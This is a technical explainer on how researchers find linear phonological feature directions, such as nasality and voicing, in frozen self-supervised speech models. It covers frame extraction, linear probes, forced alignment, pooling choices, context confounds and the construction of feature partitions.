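# Probing frozen self-supervised speech models with phonological feature directions

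## Speech models, phonological features and linear probes

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of the signal. Probing with phonological feature directions tests whether such a model has learned to separate speech sounds by the properties phoneticians use to describe them, such as nasality. The consonants [m], [n] and the last sound of *sing* are nasal because air escapes through the nose, while [b], [d] and [g] are oral. A researcher averages the model's internal activations over the nasal sounds in a set of recordings and over the oral ones, then draws the line that joins the two averages. If the model represents nasality along this line, nasal and oral sounds will fall at different places on it, including sounds not used to draw it.

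Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested 19 phonological features in recordings from 96 languages and found linear directions for them, though the directions behave far more regularly in some models than in others. A feature's direction can also show how clearly a person speaks. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, compared a healthy speaker with a speaker who has severe dysarthria, a motor speech disorder caused by neurological damage. They used d′, which measures the gap between two sets of sounds in units of their spread. For nasal and oral consonants, d′ was 4.2 in the healthy speaker and 1.1 in the speaker with dysarthria.

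### From waveform to frames

Most of this work uses wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which share nearly the same architecture. As Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe in *wav2vec 2.0*, the input is the raw waveform, at 16,000 samples per second. Seven convolutional layers shorten it step by step, each sliding short learned filters along the output of the layer below. Their strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 multiply to 320, so the last layer outputs one vector for every 320 samples, a 20-millisecond step called a frame. Each frame's vector draws on 400 samples, about 25 milliseconds, which is shorter than most speech sounds.

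A stack of transformer layers then processes the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every frame's vector using a weighted mix of all the other frames in the recording. The number of frames stays the same, but each vector can now depend on the whole utterance. The BASE size has 12 transformer layers and 768 numbers per frame, and the LARGE size has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per frame. A two-second recording gives about 100 frames, and in a LARGE model each frame has 25 vectors that a researcher could probe, one from the convolutional stage and one from each transformer layer.

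The choice of layer matters because the two stages encode different information. The convolutional vectors mostly describe local acoustics, much as a spectrogram does. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that in later transformer layers the central frame of a sound, such as a [b], also carries information about the sounds just before and after it.

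### Training without phone labels

In wav2vec 2.0, training masks about 49% of the frames before they reach the transformer, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, and puts the same filler vector in place of each. Meanwhile a separate module turns the unmasked convolutional output into entries from a learned inventory of codes. For each masked frame $t$, the transformer's output $c_t$ has to pick out the true code $q_t$ from a set $Q_t$ that also holds 100 distractors from other masked frames of the same utterance. The main part of the loss is

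$$\mathcal{L}_m=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q\in Q_t}\exp(\cos(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)},\qquad \kappa=0.1 .$$

The loss shrinks as $c_t$ points more towards the true code and less towards the others. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.8 gets about twenty times the weight of one with 0.5. A smaller second term in the loss encourages the model to use all its codes.

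The cosine in that formula is cosine similarity, which comes up again and again in probing work:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal (at right angles), so their cosine is 0. Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. A high cosine means little without a baseline. Choi and colleagues found that the average cosines in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 all approach 1, whether the vectors come from the same phone or from different ones.

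HuBERT uses ordinary classification instead of a choice among distractors. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) began with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum in a short window of sound. They sorted these into 100 groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers points around a set number of centres, and trained the model to predict the group number of each masked frame. They then clustered that model's activations into 500 groups and trained a second model to predict the new group numbers. The clusters correspond only roughly to speech sounds. According to Hsu and colleagues, this is acceptable because the method depends more on consistent labels than on correct ones.

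*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into part of some training utterances. The model must still predict the cluster labels of the original speech, so it has to distinguish the main voice from the other. Its training data is also more varied, with 94,000 hours of audio that include podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings, while the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on up to 60,000 hours of audiobooks. WavLM also changes the transformer slightly, so that the effect of the distance between two frames depends on what the frames contain.

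These models receive no phone labels during pre-training, so they learn about speech sounds only because it helps them fill the gaps. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tracked this learning by training HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and testing saved copies along the way. They found that phoneme identity mostly has to be learned. After 100 training steps, a classifier reading the best layer identified 38 English phonemes with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.18. After 650,000 steps, the score was 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Detecting the boundaries between sounds depended less on training, because a sudden change in the signal is easy to find even in a barely trained network. Boundary scores were already 0.65 to 0.68 after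 100 steps and rose only to 0.76 and 0.79.

### Phones, phonemes and features

A phone, written in square brackets, is a speech sound as someone pronounces it. A phoneme, written between slashes, is a category of sound that distinguishes words in a particular language. English speakers release the /p/ of *pin* with a puff of air, [pʰ], and the /p/ of *spin* without one, [p]. These are two phones but one phoneme, since no pair of English words differs by the puff alone. Hindi has such pairs, so the two sounds belong to different phonemes there.

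Phonological features cut across both. Each is a property, such as voicing or nasality, that groups some sounds together and sets them apart from others. Five consonants are enough to show the pattern:

| Phone | Voicing | Nasality | Where the mouth closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | − | − | both lips |
| [b] | + | − | both lips |
| [t] | − | − | tongue tip on the ridge behind the upper teeth |
| [d] | + | − | tongue tip on the ridge behind the upper teeth |
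| [m] | + | + | both lips |

Voicing occurs when the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, adding regular, low-frequency energy that lowers the average frequency of the spectrum. Nasality depends on the soft palate, or velum, which lowers to open a passage between the throat and nose called the velopharyngeal port. The lips close for both [b] and [m]. In [b], trapped air builds up pressure and escapes in a short burst when the lips part. In [m], air leaves through the nose throughout, so a low murmur replaces the burst. The nasal cavities also damp the sound, which broadens the lowest resonance of the vocal tract.

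The table also suggests how a model might arrange features linearly. [b] differs from [p] just as [d] differs from [t], so if voicing has its own direction, the vector from [t] to [d], added to [p], should give roughly [b]. In their work on phonetic context, Choi and colleagues describe the vector for [m] as a sum that includes vectors for voicing, nasality and closure at the lips. Such a sum is easiest to separate when its components are orthogonal, but the vectors for real features are not always orthogonal. PanPhon, the feature database used in many of these experiments, marks [m] but not [b] as sonorant, a feature of sounds made without a strong obstruction of the airflow. Comparing nasals with oral stops therefore also compares sonorants with non-sonorants, and in WavLM the nasal, sonorant and voicing directions partly align.

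### Linear probes on frozen models

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the linear version as

$$\hat y=g(W h_\ell+b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, labelled examples determine $W$ and $b$, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no contrast such as nasal against oral, $W$ reduces to a single vector $w$, and the prediction depends only on whether $w\cdot h_\ell+b$ is above or below zero. That $w$ is a direction in activation space. A feature direction is the same kind of object found by a cheaper route: instead of adjusting $w$ until the errors are few, the researcher subtracts one average from another.

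The name "linear probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network to measure how well a flat boundary could separate the classes there. The probes did not affect the network's training. Speech researchers likewise freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged. If the nasal and oral labels could change the weights, training would build the contrast into the network, and a high score would show only that the network can learn nasality from labels.

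Freezing a model fixes its weights, but the probe can still do some learning of its own. *How to Probe* (2025) argues that a linear probe can only form weighted sums of frozen features, so its output has to reflect what the model already holds. This is mostly right, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed where the argument fails. They trained probes on ELMo, a text model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the probes again. Linguistic knowledge does not help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

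| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on the memorisation task, which is the main practical argument for a linear readout. But the linear probe still scored 71.2% on memorisation, so memorisation is a concern for speech probes too. A probe trained on many examples of [m] and [n] may do well on new recordings of them because it has learned those two phones, without having found anything that nasals share. Testing for a shared nasal feature requires phones that were not in the probe's training data.

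Pimentel and colleagues argue against preferring simple probes, as Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*. They say that whoever wants the best estimate of how much information a representation contains should use the most powerful probe available. That is reasonable for that question, but a strong enough classifier can recover phones from the waveform itself, so its success on a model's activations shows little about what the model has done with the sound. Researchers who study feature directions want to know how the information is arranged, and whether one straight line is enough to read it. The choice of probe sometimes makes little difference. When Tanibata and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their phoneme probe for HuBERT, the best layers stayed the same at the three checkpoints they compared.

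A linear probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. Belinkov treats this as the main limitation of the method, and cites work in which probes recovered a property from models whose training task did not require it.

Probing results also depend on the labels. In *Probing in the Wild*, Shang, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for PanPhon features on a frozen Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model. For nasality, the F1 score was 0.78 on Beijing speech but averaged only 0.58 on seven other Mandarin varieties. For labial (lip) sounds, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The model may encode nasality less cleanly outside Beijing, or the automatic phone recogniser that produced the labels may have made more mistakes there. Shang and colleagues argue that recogniser errors should have hurt all features about equally, but a recogniser can easily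 be worse at nasals than at labials.

### TIMIT and VoxAngeles

Many tests avoid this problem by using recordings in which people have checked where each phone begins and ends. For English, the usual choice is TIMIT. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993), its catalogue entry, lists 630 speakers of eight American dialects, about 70% of them men. Each speaker read ten sentences, for a total of roughly five hours of speech. Every recording comes with a file that lists its phones and their sample numbers. In an example from NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the first consonant of *she* runs from sample 7,470 to sample 9,840, which is 148 milliseconds, or about seven frames of model output. The burst of the [d] in *dark* lasts 410 samples, just over one frame.

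All 630 TIMIT speakers read the same two dialect sentences. Tanibata and colleagues leave these out so that no sentence occurs in both the training and test portions. The standard test portion then has 1,344 utterances from 168 speakers.

The data for the other languages come from VoxAngeles, which Chodroff, Pažon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Phonetic Segmentation of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive*. They built it from fieldwork recordings that linguists made between the 1960s and the 1990s. An alignment program trained on English placed the first boundaries, and two phonetically trained annotators corrected them by hand. The corpus covers 95 languages from 21 families, with 5,445 recordings of single words and 22,825 phone intervals. English is not included, so many of the sounds are new to a model trained only on English. The phones are also longer than TIMIT's, averaging 132 milliseconds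 according to *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026).

The collection covers many languages but has little data for many of them. Half of the languages have 49 recordings or fewer, the sound quality varies considerably, and the 22,825 intervals are spread over 568 phones, an average of about 40 each. Choi and colleagues kept only the phones that PanPhon lists and that occur at least 50 times, which left 57. Their phone analogies across 95 languages therefore use only about a tenth of the phones in the collection, all among the most common.

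## Turning recordings into one vector per phone

A speech model outputs a vector every 20 milliseconds, but computing a feature direction requires one vector for each spoken phone. A researcher uses a transcript to find when each phone begins and ends, then reduces the model's vectors between those times to a single vector. Neighbouring sounds can affect that vector, and therefore the averages that define a direction.

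### Finding the boundaries

A trained phonetician needs roughly 40 to 100 hours to mark the boundaries in one hour of speech by hand, according to *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, so TIMIT's five hours would take 200 to 500 hours. Labellers also disagree a little about where a sound ends, and two of them typically put about 93% of their boundaries within 20 milliseconds of each other.

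For larger collections, researchers use a forced aligner, a program that uses a recording and its transcript to find when each sound occurs. It is called "forced" because the transcript fixes the order of the phones, leaving only their timing to be found. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used aligner, which combines a pronunciation dictionary with an acoustic model. The dictionary converts *rang* to [ɹ], [æ], [ŋ]. The acoustic model, which for English is trained on about 3,500 hours of speech, scores how well each 10-millisecond step of the recording fits each phone. A search procedure called the Viterbi algorithm then finds the boundaries that give the best fit for the whole sequence.

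A phone can sound different depending on its neighbours. The Montreal Forced Aligner documentation page *Hidden Markov Models* gives the example of *paid* and *spade*, where the /p/ differs as it does in *pin* and *spin*. The aligner's acoustic model therefore keeps separate versions of a phone for different neighbours, and merges versions that sound alike when examples are scarce.

The phone labels come from the dictionary. If a speaker drops a sound that the dictionary lists, the aligner may still have to assign it an interval, and the resulting vector will have the label of a sound the speaker didn't make. Dictionaries that list several pronunciations of a word reduce this problem.

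McAuliffe and colleagues report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds, less than one frame, on four datasets in English, Japanese and Korean, but some boundaries are off by more. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* gave the aligner correct transcripts and counted a boundary as right if it fell within 20 milliseconds of the hand-marked one. The aligner scored 82 on TIMIT and 67 on Thai, where 100 is perfect.

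### An 80-millisecond phone, frame by frame

Suppose an aligner places an [m] between 1.006 and 1.086 seconds. Its length of 80 milliseconds is close to the TIMIT average of 83. The interval runs from sample 16,096 to sample 17,376, and dividing by the model's 320-sample step gives 50.3 and 54.3. Choi and colleagues, in *[b] = [d]*, round the start down to 50 and the end up to 55, then take frames 50 through 54. Muller and colleagues keep only the frames whose centre lies inside the interval, which leaves out frame 54.

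| Frame | Audio it covers (seconds) | Part inside the [m] |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000–1.025 | 19 of 25 ms |
| 51 | 1.020–1.045 | all |
| 52 | 1.040–1.065 | all |
| 53 | 1.060–1.085 | all |
| 54 | 1.080–1.105 | 6 of 25 ms |

Frame 54 mostly covers the next sound. If we average all five frames, a fifth of the audio they cover lies outside the [m]. Leaving out frame 54 reduces that share to 6%.

These figures hold only for the convolutional stage, since in the transformer every frame can draw on the whole recording. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) measured how much of the recording the models use. They cut recordings down to a window around a frame and measured how much its vector changed. They also calculated how strongly a tiny change at each point in the input would affect the vector. In HuBERT, a frame depended on about two seconds of speech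 on either side, or some 24 phones at TIMIT's average length. But most of the influence came from the frame's own position, and it fell sharply with distance. The influence of the surrounding speech grew from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off.

### Averaging, taking the centre frame, or cutting the audio

Write $f(x)$ for the sequence of vectors that the model produces from a recording $x$. The phone runs from sample $t_s$ to sample $t_e$, which correspond to frames $t'_s$ and $t'_e$, and $c$ is its central frame. The three common ways to obtain a phone vector are

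$$r_{\text{mean}}=\operatorname{avg}\big(f(x)[t'_s:t'_e]\big),\qquad r_{\text{centre}}=f(x)[c],\qquad r_{\text{cut}}=\operatorname{avg}\big(f(x[t_s:t_e])\big).$$

Averaging the frames keeps everything that happens during the phone and the context that the transformer has added to each frame, but it also includes the edge frames. Using only the centre frame, number 52 in the example, avoids the edges but still keeps the transformer's context. Cutting the audio first removes that context, because the model receives only the 80 milliseconds of the [m]. Traces of the neighbouring sounds remain even then, because the tongue and lips are already moving from one sound to the next during the [m] (coarticulation). When a clip is too short for the model, Choi and colleagues widen it equally on both sides, which brings back some of the adjacent sounds.

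In their work on phonetic context, Choi and colleagues compared the mean with the centre frame using phone analogies, which test whether arithmetic such as [d] − [t] + [p] lands near [b]. The centre frame did as well as the mean, and often better, in both TIMIT and VoxAngeles, so the regular arrangement of phones does not come from averaging over time. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) uses the centre frame because misplaced phone boundaries affect it less.

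For whole words, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) found that the centre frame preserved more of a word's identity, while the mean preserved more of its meaning. The choice of method also matters for stop consonants. TIMIT marks the closure and the burst of a [p] as separate segments, which Choi and colleagues merge in *[b] = [d]*. The centre of the merged interval can fall in the near-silent closure, and then the vector contains only as much information about the burst as the transformer has brought in from later frames.

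Cutting the audio made phone analogies fail more often in the speech models. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context. Another possible reason is that an 80-millisecond clip yields only three frames and is very unlike the utterances the models trained on. With MFCCs, however, cutting raised the share of analogies that held on TIMIT from 19% to 67%, higher than the 61% that wav2vec 2.0 reached with averaged frames. Choi and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from adjusting the loudness of each phone separately instead of over the whole utterance. A spectral baseline can therefore look weak just because the researcher extracted its phone vectors in the way that suits the neural model.

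### How one frame represents several phones

In the same work on phonetic context, Choi and colleagues asked what the transformer adds to a frame. They proposed that a frame's vector is a sum of feature vectors for the current phone and the phones around it. A frame in the middle of the vowel of *sing* would contain the vowel's features, a component for "the previous phone is strident" (a hissing sound such as [s]) and another for "the next phone is nasal". They tested four predictions of this idea on the LARGE versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

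If the idea is right, a single frame should support phone analogies without averaging, and the centre-frame results confirmed this. A frame should also support analogies about neighbouring phones. To test this, Choi and colleagues took the centre frame of each phone and labelled it with the features of a phone one or two places away. Analogies about the immediately preceding and following phones sometimes held, mainly in the later layers, but those about phones two places away almost never did.

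They also ran the test in reverse, looking for one phone's features in frames from the phones around it. The pattern was clearest for WavLM, with success high throughout the phone itself, lower in the adjacent phones and close to zero beyond them. HuBERT showed a similar pattern on TIMIT but a less clear one on VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both. Spectrograms and MFCCs worked only within the phone.

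The third prediction concerns how a model could keep the positions apart. Suppose it used one voicing vector for every position. A voiced phone after a voiceless one would then add up to the same sum as a voiceless phone after a voiced one, and nothing in the frame would show which was which. Separate directions for each position solve the problem. Choi and colleagues computed them as differences of averages:

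$$v^{k}_{\text{voicing}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h \mid p^{k}\text{ is voiced}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h \mid p^{k}\text{ is voiceless}\big],\qquad k=-2,-1,0,+1,+2.$$

The vector $h$ always comes from the centre frame of the current phone $p^0$, and $k$ only changes which phone supplies the label. Setting $k=0$ gives the ordinary voicing direction, and setting $k=-1$ gives a direction for "the previous phone is voiced".

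They did this for eight features in the final layer of WavLM. Directions for different positions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines much closer to zero than those between related features at the same position. The features were related to one another in the same way within each position. For instance, the vectors for high and low vowels pointed in opposite directions. The vectors were longest for the current phone, shorter for its immediate neighbours and shortest for phones two places away. A frame therefore still contains some information about phones two places away, even though analogies about them fail. Choi and colleagues think the analogy test misses this information because a single frame mixes so many components.

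Near-orthogonality by itself is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine only about 0.03 away from zero. The repeated pattern of relations is more convincing, because random directions would be unlikely to reproduce it at five positions.

The last prediction was that frames would switch from one direction to another at phone boundaries. Choi and colleagues took boundaries in TIMIT where a feature changes, for example from voiceless to voiced, and measured eleven frames around each. Before such a boundary, frames should align with the direction for "the next phone is voiced", and after it with the one for "this phone is voiced". On average, the two alignment curves crossed at the frame where TIMIT's annotators had placed the boundary. At the end of a voiced phone, alignment shifted in the same way from "this phone is voiced" to "the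 previous phone was voiced". A model that simply blended a fixed stretch of time around each frame would not be expected to switch there. The directions and the boundaries came from the same portion of TIMIT, so this was not a test on held-out data. In a complete sentence, some phones also showed less regular steps than the average curves suggest.

The segmentation method in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* gives some independent support. It used linear regression to predict the previous phone's features from the current frame, then looked for places where the prediction matched an earlier frame better than the current one. Adding this signal to a boundary detector raised its score slightly, from 77.6 to 78.7 on TIMIT and from 72.7 to 73.3 on VoxAngeles.

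The models may store information about neighbouring sounds in each phone's vector because they were trained to fill masked gaps, which is easier with information about the sounds on either side. When Choi and colleagues masked ten frames at a time, the vectors that HuBERT and WavLM produced for the gap came closer to the unmasked ones with every layer. In wav2vec 2.0, the match peaked partway through the layers and then declined. Choi and colleagues offer the training task as one possible interpretation, but they did not train a model without masking to see whether the position-specific directions disappear.

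### When the neighbours enter the direction

Neighbouring sounds cancel out of a feature direction only if both sets of phones have the same neighbours equally often. If a frame really is a sum of position-specific components, the difference between sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\bar h_A-\bar h_B=\sum_{k}\sum_{f}\big(s^{k}_{f,A}-s^{k}_{f,B}\big)\,v^{k}_{f},$$

where $s^{k}_{f,A}$ is the share of tokens in set $A$ whose phone at position $k$ has feature $f$. For the feature under study, at position 0, the difference in shares is 1. Any other feature that is more common around one set than the other adds a piece of its own vector.

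English [ŋ], for example, never begins a word and always follows a vowel. [ɡ] can begin a word, so it often follows a pause or a consonant. Suppose only 60% of [ɡ] tokens follow a vowel. The direction from [ɡ] to [ŋ] then contains the nasality vector plus 0.4 times the vector for "the previous phone is a vowel". If the preceding-vowel vector is half as long as the nasality vector and orthogonal to it, a [ɡ] after a vowel will lie about a tenth of the way further towards [ŋ] than a [ɡ] after a pause, even though the two don't differ in nasality.

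That error is modest if the model encodes nasality well, but a model that encoded no nasality could still separate [ŋ] from [ɡ] on this test by the preceding vowel alone. Using orthogonal subspaces doesn't prevent this, because the unwanted component is orthogonal to the real one and so nothing cancels it. Muller and colleagues include [ŋ] among the nasals in their nasality contrast, and both they and Choi and colleagues average over all the tokens in a set, regardless of context. Broad sets reduce the problem, since [m] and [n] can begin words, but they do not remove it. In VoxAngeles, which consists of single words, 39% of boundaries are next to silence, compared with 9% in TIMIT.

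The most direct remedy is to compare phones in the same surroundings. *Rang* and *rag* put [ŋ] and [ɡ] after the same two sounds, as do *sang* and *sag*. With a larger collection, a researcher can sort the tokens by context, subtract the averages within each context, and only then combine the differences:

$$d=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(\bar h_{A,c}-\bar h_{B,c}\big),$$

where $C$ contains the contexts in which both sets occur often enough. Each context counts equally, however many tokens it has. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026) computes the averages this requires, one for each phone with a given left neighbour or pair of neighbours. It tries two versions, one that uses only the frames of the central phone and one that also includes the frames of its neighbours. For balancing, only the version with the central phone's frames makes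 sense.

Exact matching leaves too little data, because with the 44 phones that Choi and colleagues use from TIMIT, each phone has 1,936 possible pairs of neighbours, most of them rare or absent. Grouping the neighbours into classes such as vowels, nasals, stops and silence is a workable compromise, similar to the merging that forced aligners do. Some contrasts can't be balanced at all. English [h] and [ŋ], for example, share no context, because [h] occurs only before vowels at the start of a syllable and [ŋ] only at the end of one.

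It also helps to test the direction in contexts that were not used to compute it. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) trained phone classifiers on phones in one context and tested them in others, on the grounds that full success would be strong evidence of a code that does not depend on neighbouring phones. *MauBERT* (2025) uses a test without a classifier, which takes two examples of one phone and one of another and checks whether the matching pair is closer together. The test is run once with the same neighbours for all three, so that the neighbours cannot help, and once with neighbours that may differ. A drop in the score in the second condition shows how much the neighbours interfere.

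### Misplaced boundaries and very short phones

If the aligner places the [m] of the earlier example 20 milliseconds too late, the rounding rule selects frames 51 to 55. Frame 55 lies entirely in the next sound and frame 54 mostly does, so two of the five averaged frames come mostly from the wrong phone. The centre frame moves from 52 to 53, which is still inside the [m], but for a phone of 30 milliseconds the same error moves the centre outside the phone.

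The switch at phone boundaries makes such errors worse. A frame just past the boundary represents the next sound as its current phone and the [m] only as the weaker "previous phone" component. If a fifth of the frames in every average come from neighbouring phones, and the two sets have similar neighbours, their averages will lie only about 80% as far apart. The tokens will also scatter more, because each includes frames from a different neighbour. Both effects lower d′ even though the model has not changed. This is a particular concern with impaired speech, where aligners make more mistakes.

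Some boundaries are hard to place because the sounds merge gradually. The detector in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* missed 57% of the TIMIT boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and an approximant (a vowel-like consonant such as [w]). Boundary errors are therefore more likely to affect directions that rely on approximants, such as sonorant, than a direction that compares [s] with [t].

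Very short phones are a problem even when their boundaries are correct. Because American English has very short sounds, such as the flap in *butter* and the unstressed vowel schwa, the Montreal Forced Aligner allows phones as short as 10 milliseconds, whereas a standard model of this type requires at least 30. Each frame of the speech model covers 25 milliseconds, so a frame containing a 10-millisecond flap also includes at least 15 milliseconds of audio from outside it. Muller and colleagues assign any interval shorter than a frame to the nearest frame, so two consecutive short phones can get the same vector despite having different labels.

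*Phone-to-audio alignment without text* (2021) doubled wav2vec 2.0's frame rate to get finer timing, either by halving the last convolutional stride or by feeding in audio at 32,000 samples per second. With a frozen model, the drawback is that the transformer then receives frames at a spacing that never occurred in its training. Leaving out intervals shorter than about 30 milliseconds is simpler, but it removes many flaps and schwas.

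## Choosing two sets of phones and computing the direction between them

Once each phone has a vector, researchers choose two sets of phones to compare, which together form a partition. They either look up each phone in a feature database or list the phones by hand. They then subtract one set's average vector from the other's to get a direction. This direction reflects every consistent difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to the feature the researchers name it after.

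### PanPhon's plus, minus and zero values

The usual database is PanPhon. Mortensen, Littell and colleagues (2016), in *PanPhon*, give 5,395 speech sounds a value for each of 21 features, mostly to do with the tongue, lips, velum and vocal folds. More recent versions have 24 features, according to *Cross-Linguistic Distinctive-Feature Constraints on Segmental Triphones* (2026). A sound has the value + if it has the property and − if it lacks it. In the lecture notes *Articulatory Features* (Mortensen, 2024), PanPhon's first author explains the third value, 0, as "unspecified", meaning that the feature is not relevant to the sound. These are some of the values in Mortensen's table:

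| Phone | Sonorant | Nasal | Voice | Strident | Labial | High | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | − | − | − | 0 | + | − | − |
| [b] | − | − | + | 0 | + | − | − |
| [m] | + | + | + | 0 | + | − | − |
| [d] | − | − | + | 0 | − | − | − |
| [n] | + | + | + | 0 | − | − | − |
| [ɡ] | − | − | + | 0 | − | + | + |
| [ŋ] | + | + | + | 0 | − | + | + |

The pairs [m] and [b], [n] and [d], and [ŋ] and [ɡ] each differ in only two of the 24 features, sonorant and nasal.

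Researchers must decide what to do with the zeros. Choi and colleagues, in *[b] = [d]*, leave them out and subtract the average of the − phones from the average of the + phones. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* computes two directions for each feature, one comparing the + phones with all other phones, zeros included, and one doing the same for the − phones. Including the zeros makes little difference for voicing, because almost every phone is either + or −, so the two directions are nearly opposite. But tenseness, which separates the vowel of *beat* from that of *bit*, applies only to vowels, so its + direction compares tense vowels with lax vowels and every consonant. Much of what it captures is therefore the difference between vowels and consonants.

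A feature can also cover sounds that seem to have little in common. PanPhon marks the vowel [i] and the consonants [k] and [ɡ] as high because the tongue body rises for all three. Choi and colleagues avoid mixing such sounds by computing separate directions for consonants and vowels.

### Nine partitions made by hand

Muller and colleagues wrote their own phone lists for the dysarthria study. In the table below, an ellipsis means that the list includes more phones than they name.

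| Feature | Positive set | Negative set | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasality | m n ŋ | p b t d k ɡ | opens the velopharyngeal port |
| Voicing | b d ɡ v z … | p t k f s … | vibrates the vocal folds |
| Stridency | s z ʃ ʒ f v … | p t k b d ɡ m n l r | forces air through a narrow gap |
| Sonorance | m n ŋ l r j w | p b t d k ɡ f v s z … | voices without obstructing the air |
| Manner | p b t d k ɡ m n ŋ | f v s z ʃ ʒ … | closes the mouth fully, not partly |
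| High | i ɪ u ʊ | ɑ æ ɛ ɔ ə ʌ | raises the tongue |
| Low | ɑ æ | i ɪ u ʊ ə ɛ | lowers the tongue |
| Back | u ʊ ɔ ɑ ʌ | i ɪ ɛ æ | draws the tongue back |
| Round | u ʊ ɔ | i ɪ ɛ ɑ æ ə ʌ | rounds the lips |

The forced aligner uses different symbols for different languages, so Muller and colleagues keep a separate file of phone lists for each language. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) applies the same method to 3,374 speakers of 12 languages.

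Some of these sets differ from the ones PanPhon would give. PanPhon marks stops and nasals as 0 for stridency, whereas Muller and colleagues put them in the negative set. Splitting the phones by PanPhon's + and − values would compare [s] with quieter fricatives such as the first sound of *thin*. The handmade sets mostly compare fricatives with sounds that have no friction, which is a much easier distinction.

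The stridency partition is nearly the manner partition reversed. The six fricatives named in the positive set for stridency are also the six named in the negative set for manner, and eight of the ten non-strident phones are in the positive set for manner. The two directions should therefore be nearly opposite. Since d′ measures only how far apart the sets are, the two scores will tend to rise and fall together.

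The handmade lists have an advantage for voicing because they contain five matched pairs, such as [b] with [p] and [z] with [s]. PanPhon's voiced consonants also include nasals and approximants, which make up 7 of the 15 voiced consonants of English, but its voiceless consonants include neither. A voicing direction computed from PanPhon therefore contains a good deal of sonorance.

### What the nasality contrast contains

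The nasality partition compares [m], [n] and [ŋ] with six stops, three of which are voiceless. If a phone's vector is a sum of feature vectors, the direction depends on how common each feature is in the two sets, just as it does for the features of neighbouring sounds. Counting each phone equally gives these shares:

| Feature | m n ŋ | p b t d k ɡ | Difference | b d ɡ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
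| Nasal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonorant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voiced | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Labial | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Place of articulation cancels out because each set has equal shares of sounds made with the lips, the tongue tip and the back of the tongue. Voicing cancels only if the comparison set is limited to [b], [d] and [ɡ].

In these sets the nasal and sonorant vectors always occur together, so we can treat them as one vector of length 1. If the voicing vector also has length 1 and is orthogonal to it, the direction from all six stops to the nasals is about 27 degrees away from the direction from [b], [d] and [ɡ] to the nasals. Along the six-stop direction, if [p] is at 0, [b] is at 0.45 and [m] is at 1.34. This places [b] a third of the way from [p] to [m], although [b] and [p] are both oral.

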